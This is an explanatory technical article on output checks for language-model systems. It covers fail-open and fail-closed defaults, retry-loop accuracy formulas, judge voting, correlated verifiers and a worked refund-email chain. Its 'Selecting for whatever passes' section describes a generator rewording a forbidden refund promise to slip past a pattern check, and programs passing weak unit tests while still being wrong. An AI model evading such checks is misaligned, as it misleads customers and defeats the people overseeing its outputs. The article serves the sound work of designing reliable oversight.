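Defaults differ even within one product. LiteLLM's built-in judge fails open, but the gateway blocks by default when it can't reach an outside security scanner from Palo Alto Networks, according to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*. The gateway always blocks if that scanner is misconfigured. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* lists the same default for another outside scanner. A company that uses the judge and a scanner together should therefore check both settings.

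The names of the settings can mislead too. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library calls the default mode "fail-safe", but this mode fails open. If a check can't run, for instance because the judge model's name is misspelled, the library reports that the check found no violation. A program that reads only this result can't distinguish a broken check from a clean output. The stricter mode, "fail-secure", raises an error instead.

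Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad drafts, blocks 5% of good ones, and fails to answer on a random 1% of all drafts. If the chain fails open, it catches 89.1% of bad drafts. If it fails closed, it blocks about 6% of good ones. Both effects are small on average, but real failures tend to cluster. During an hour-long outage, a chain that fails open runs without a judge, and one that fails closed sends no email.

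Many failures are temporary, so a program can run the check again before applying either policy. Temporal's sample allows three attempts but doesn't repeat a request that can never succeed, such as one with an invalid password or the name of a retired model. If no attempt succeeds, a company that answers by email can put the draft in a queue for an employee. Customers in a live chat can't wait as long, so the company may need a standard reply that is safe to send without a check.

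If the judge and the generator use the same model connection, a faulty judge can interrupt the generator. LiteLLM temporarily stops using a connection that keeps failing, and it counts the judge's failures as well as ordinary ones.

### The retry formula

A retry loop generates another output whenever a check rejects the last one. With enough attempts, a model often produces a correct answer, but recognizing it is difficult. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had Llama 3 8B answer 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each, and 98.4% of the problems received at least one correct answer. The researchers then tried picking answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with a correct final answer by less than one percentage point at most, from 40.5% to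 41.4%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how much retrying can achieve with an imperfect check. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ (tau) the chance that the check accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, which is the check's miss rate. Then:

a = τ × p

s = τ × p + f × (1 − p)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is correct and the check accepts it, and s is the chance that the check accepts an attempt at all. For the loop to end with a correct answer on the third attempt, the check must reject two attempts and then accept a correct one, which has a probability of (1 − s)² × a. Adding up these probabilities for every attempt from the first to the Nth gives:

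chance of a correct result = a × [1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N − 1)] = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the check accepts an output within N attempts. More attempts bring it closer to 1. The factor a/s is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Retrying doesn't change this share, so the chance of a correct result can't exceed a/s.

The table compares a good generator with a weak one when the check accepts 95% of correct attempts (τ = 0.95) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3).

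| Attempts allowed | Good generator (p = 0.7): correct | Wrong | Nothing accepted | Weak generator (p = 0.2): correct | Wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 19.0% | 24.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 29.8% | 37.7% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 86.8% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 36.0% | 45.5% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 41.5% | 52.5% | 6.0% |
| No limit | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% | 44.2% | 55.8% | 0% |

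Retrying works well for the good generator, and most of the benefit comes from the second attempt. For the weak generator, every additional attempt produces more wrong results than correct ones. A company that would rather send nothing than a wrong answer shouldn't use this generator at all, even without retries.

Lowering the miss rate raises the ceiling a great deal. If the check accepted only 5% of wrong attempts, the weak generator's ceiling would rise from 44% to 83%. If this stricter check also rejected half of all correct attempts, the ceiling would still be 71%, because the loop can replace a good draft that it rejected. However, the loop would need more attempts. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that a loop without a limit needs 1/s attempts on average. For the weak generator, that is 2.3 attempts with the original check and 7.1 with the check that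 accepts 5% of wrong attempts and half of correct ones.

When an AI agent has only one attempt, a strict check can reduce the number of problems it solves. Iyengar studied an agent that repaired faults in real software and a language model that judged its repairs. With one attempt, the agent resolved 32.5% of the faults without a check and 25.1% when the judge could reject the repair. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more. Submitting nothing counted as no better than submitting a faulty repair in this comparison, so the judge would look more useful if faulty repairs were penalised.

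### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, so a rejected attempt doesn't affect the next one. It also applies to one task at a time, because p, τ and f can differ between tasks.

Using the average p for a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes retrying look more effective than it is. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer to the mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from the rates for the individual problems. This figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

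The attempts can also be too similar. A generator that gets the notice period wrong may write "30 days" in all five drafts, and a program that compares the figure with the contract will then reject all five. Iyengar acknowledges that the formula doesn't cover such near-duplicates.

### Imperfect unit tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had earlier reported a ceiling of this kind in programming. The study used the unit tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as the check, and a much larger collection of tests, HumanEval+, to measure whether the accepted programs were correct. Even with unlimited retries to pass the original tests, several weaker models did worse than GPT-4o did in a single attempt.

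One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones. For example, they were less likely to follow the requested style for naming variables.

This result also affects how to interpret some reported successes of retrying. Brown and colleagues report that giving one model 250 attempts instead of one raised the share of software issues it solved from 15.9% to 56%. They counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the project's unit tests, so a faulty repair that passed would have counted as a solution.

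Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of four models, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

They also found that later acceptances were less trustworthy, because easy tasks leave the loop early and hard ones remain. Suppose, for example, that 80% of the telephone company's requests are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct draft, and 20% are hard, with a 20% chance. The check is the one from the earlier table.

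| Draft | Hard requests among those still open | Correct drafts among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 91% |
| Second | 55% | 77% |
| Third | 86% | 57% |

The company should therefore trust a draft that passed on the third attempt less than one that passed on the first, even if the judge gave both the same score.

The two papers on retrying mostly use "false positive" to mean different things. Stroebl and colleagues mainly count the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar counts the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which is higher for strong models. The HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna 7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both results can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. At those rates, if the weak model were right 5% of the time and the strong one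 90%, wrong programs would make up 22% of the weak model's accepted programs and 3% of the strong one's.

### Asking more judges

Taking the majority verdict of several judges can lower the ceiling on accuracy, because voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely. If each call to a judge has a 75% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, the majority of nine independent calls will accept it 95% of the time. If the chance per call is 25%, that falls to 5%.

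Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one call accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that the majority of k calls accepts. Iyengar proves that k calls lower the share of accepted answers that are correct if and only if:

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

In words, voting does harm when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Iyengar tested this with eight model judges and 100 answers by Llama 3.1 70B to each problem in two collections. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The extra calls therefore narrowly met the condition for doing harm. They lowered the ceiling on 61%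 of the problems but barely changed the average ceiling, so their main effect was to multiply the cost by nine.

On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, nine calls let through a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. The share of questions with a correct final answer rose by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts and 4.8 with 64. A company can find out which case applies by running several judges on a sample of labeled drafts.

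Requiring every judge to accept is stricter than taking a majority, but here too the gains shrink if the judges share errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* works through an example in which half of the answers are correct and each check accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the accepted answers would be correct. If the checks' verdicts on wrong answers had a correlation of 0.3, 95.3% would be correct, so about 20 times as many of the accepted answers would be wrong. Later checks catch fewer errors in this case because the wrong answers that reach them have already passed similar checks.

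Real checks also reject some correct answers. If some wrong answers pass almost every time but few correct ones do, a chain beyond a certain length removes correct answers faster than wrong ones, so each additional check lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct.

### Selecting for whatever passes

A retry loop stops when an output passes the check, either because the output is good or because the check can't detect its fault. Suppose that of every 100 drafts, 60 contain no refund promise, 30 make one in wording on the company's list, and 10 make one in other words. A pattern check for the listed wording passes 70 drafts, including the 10 with unlisted promises. If employees answer the other 30 customers, 10 customers in 100 receive a promise. If the generator retries until a draft passes, the number rises to about 14, because one in seven passing drafts contains a promise.

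Feedback can make this worse. If the company tells the generator that the word "guarantee" caused the rejection, the generator may replace "we guarantee a refund" with "you can count on getting your money back". The new draft passes the check but still promises a refund. If the generator reworded the promise in 15 of the 30 rejected drafts and removed it from the other 15, then 25 customers in 100 would receive the promise.

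Feedback is more useful when it gives the reason for the rule, as in "This customer is not entitled to a refund, so the reply must not suggest one." Naming the rule is safer for errors of form, although a model told that a field is required can still guess its value.

Unlike training against a verifier, such a loop leaves the generator's parameters unchanged, but it does change the prompt. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) point out in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* that a check that is reliable on separate outputs can still accept more and more wrong ones when a generator adapts to the check's verdicts. The retry formula doesn't apply in that case because the attempts depend on each other.

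One proposed stopping rule allows any kind of adaptation. It needs numerical scores from the check and records of past runs in which someone has labeled every output. In each round, a program compares the new output's score with the scores of wrong outputs from the same round of past runs, then converts the comparison into a number. That number averages at most 1 when the output is wrong, so a wrong output can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. If the loop has five rounds and accepts only an output that reaches 100, it will accept a wrong output in at most 5% of runs.

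In this simple version, the number can be at most one more than the count of past wrong outputs for that round. The company would therefore need at least 99 labeled bad drafts for each of the five rounds. Hegazy and colleagues add a calibration step that can lower the threshold. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the old ones, so the company would need new records if it replaced the generator. The researchers tested the method on simulated data and protein design, so whether it works well for checking text is still unknown.

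### Limits and human review

A retry loop without a limit can run forever if no draft can pass the checks. For example, if the reply has to quote a 16-digit order number that matches the check's pattern for card numbers, every correct draft will fail. With a good generator, a limit of two or three drafts captures most of the benefit of retrying. Repeated rejection suggests that the request is hard or the check is wrong, and a person can tell which.

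One retry can greatly reduce the number of emails an employee has to handle. Suppose the company sends 1,000 emails, 1% of first drafts are bad, and the chain blocks 6.9% of good drafts. Without a retry, employees would receive about 68 good drafts along with the bad ones. If a new draft has the same chance of a false block, one retry would leave only about 5 of those 68 requests for an employee. A retry helps less when something in the request, such as the order number, causes the block.

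If bad outputs are rare, most of what these reviewers see will be false alarms. *HALLMARK* estimates that if 2% of citations were invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independently developed verifier would be right. Reviewers who see this many false alarms may start approving drafts without reading them, so the company has to keep false blocks rare enough that reviewers take every block seriously.

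### The refund email in a complete chain

Suppose the telephone company runs the cancellation email and its three faults through a chain that allows two drafts and fails closed. The chain runs every check on the first draft, even if an early one fails. Stopping at the first failure would save a judge call, but the chain would then report only one fault at a time to the generator, and both drafts could be used up before any check flagged the refund.

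| Step | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern check | Finds the account number; a program masks all but the last three digits | Finds nothing |
| Comparison with the contract | Rejects "30 days" | Accepts "14 days" |
| Judge with the refund policy and account history | Rejects the promise of $120 | Rejects "We usually refund people in your position" |
| Result | New draft | Employee |

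After the first rejection, the company starts a new conversation with the generator. The prompt contains the customer's message, the notice period from the contract and a statement that no refund is due. It leaves out the failed draft because the generator might copy it. OpenAI's guide similarly advises developers to add a message to the conversation history only after it has passed the checks, because a blocked message would otherwise go back to the model on every later turn.

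The second draft corrects the notice period but hints at a refund in words that aren't on the company's list. The judge rejects it, and the loop reaches its retry limit. An employee receives both drafts with the reasons for each rejection, deletes the sentence about refunds from the second draft and sends the rest.

If the judge had timed out, the second draft would have gone to the same employee. If the judge had wrongly accepted the draft, the customer would have received a misleading email, but the separate authorization step would still have blocked the $120 payment.
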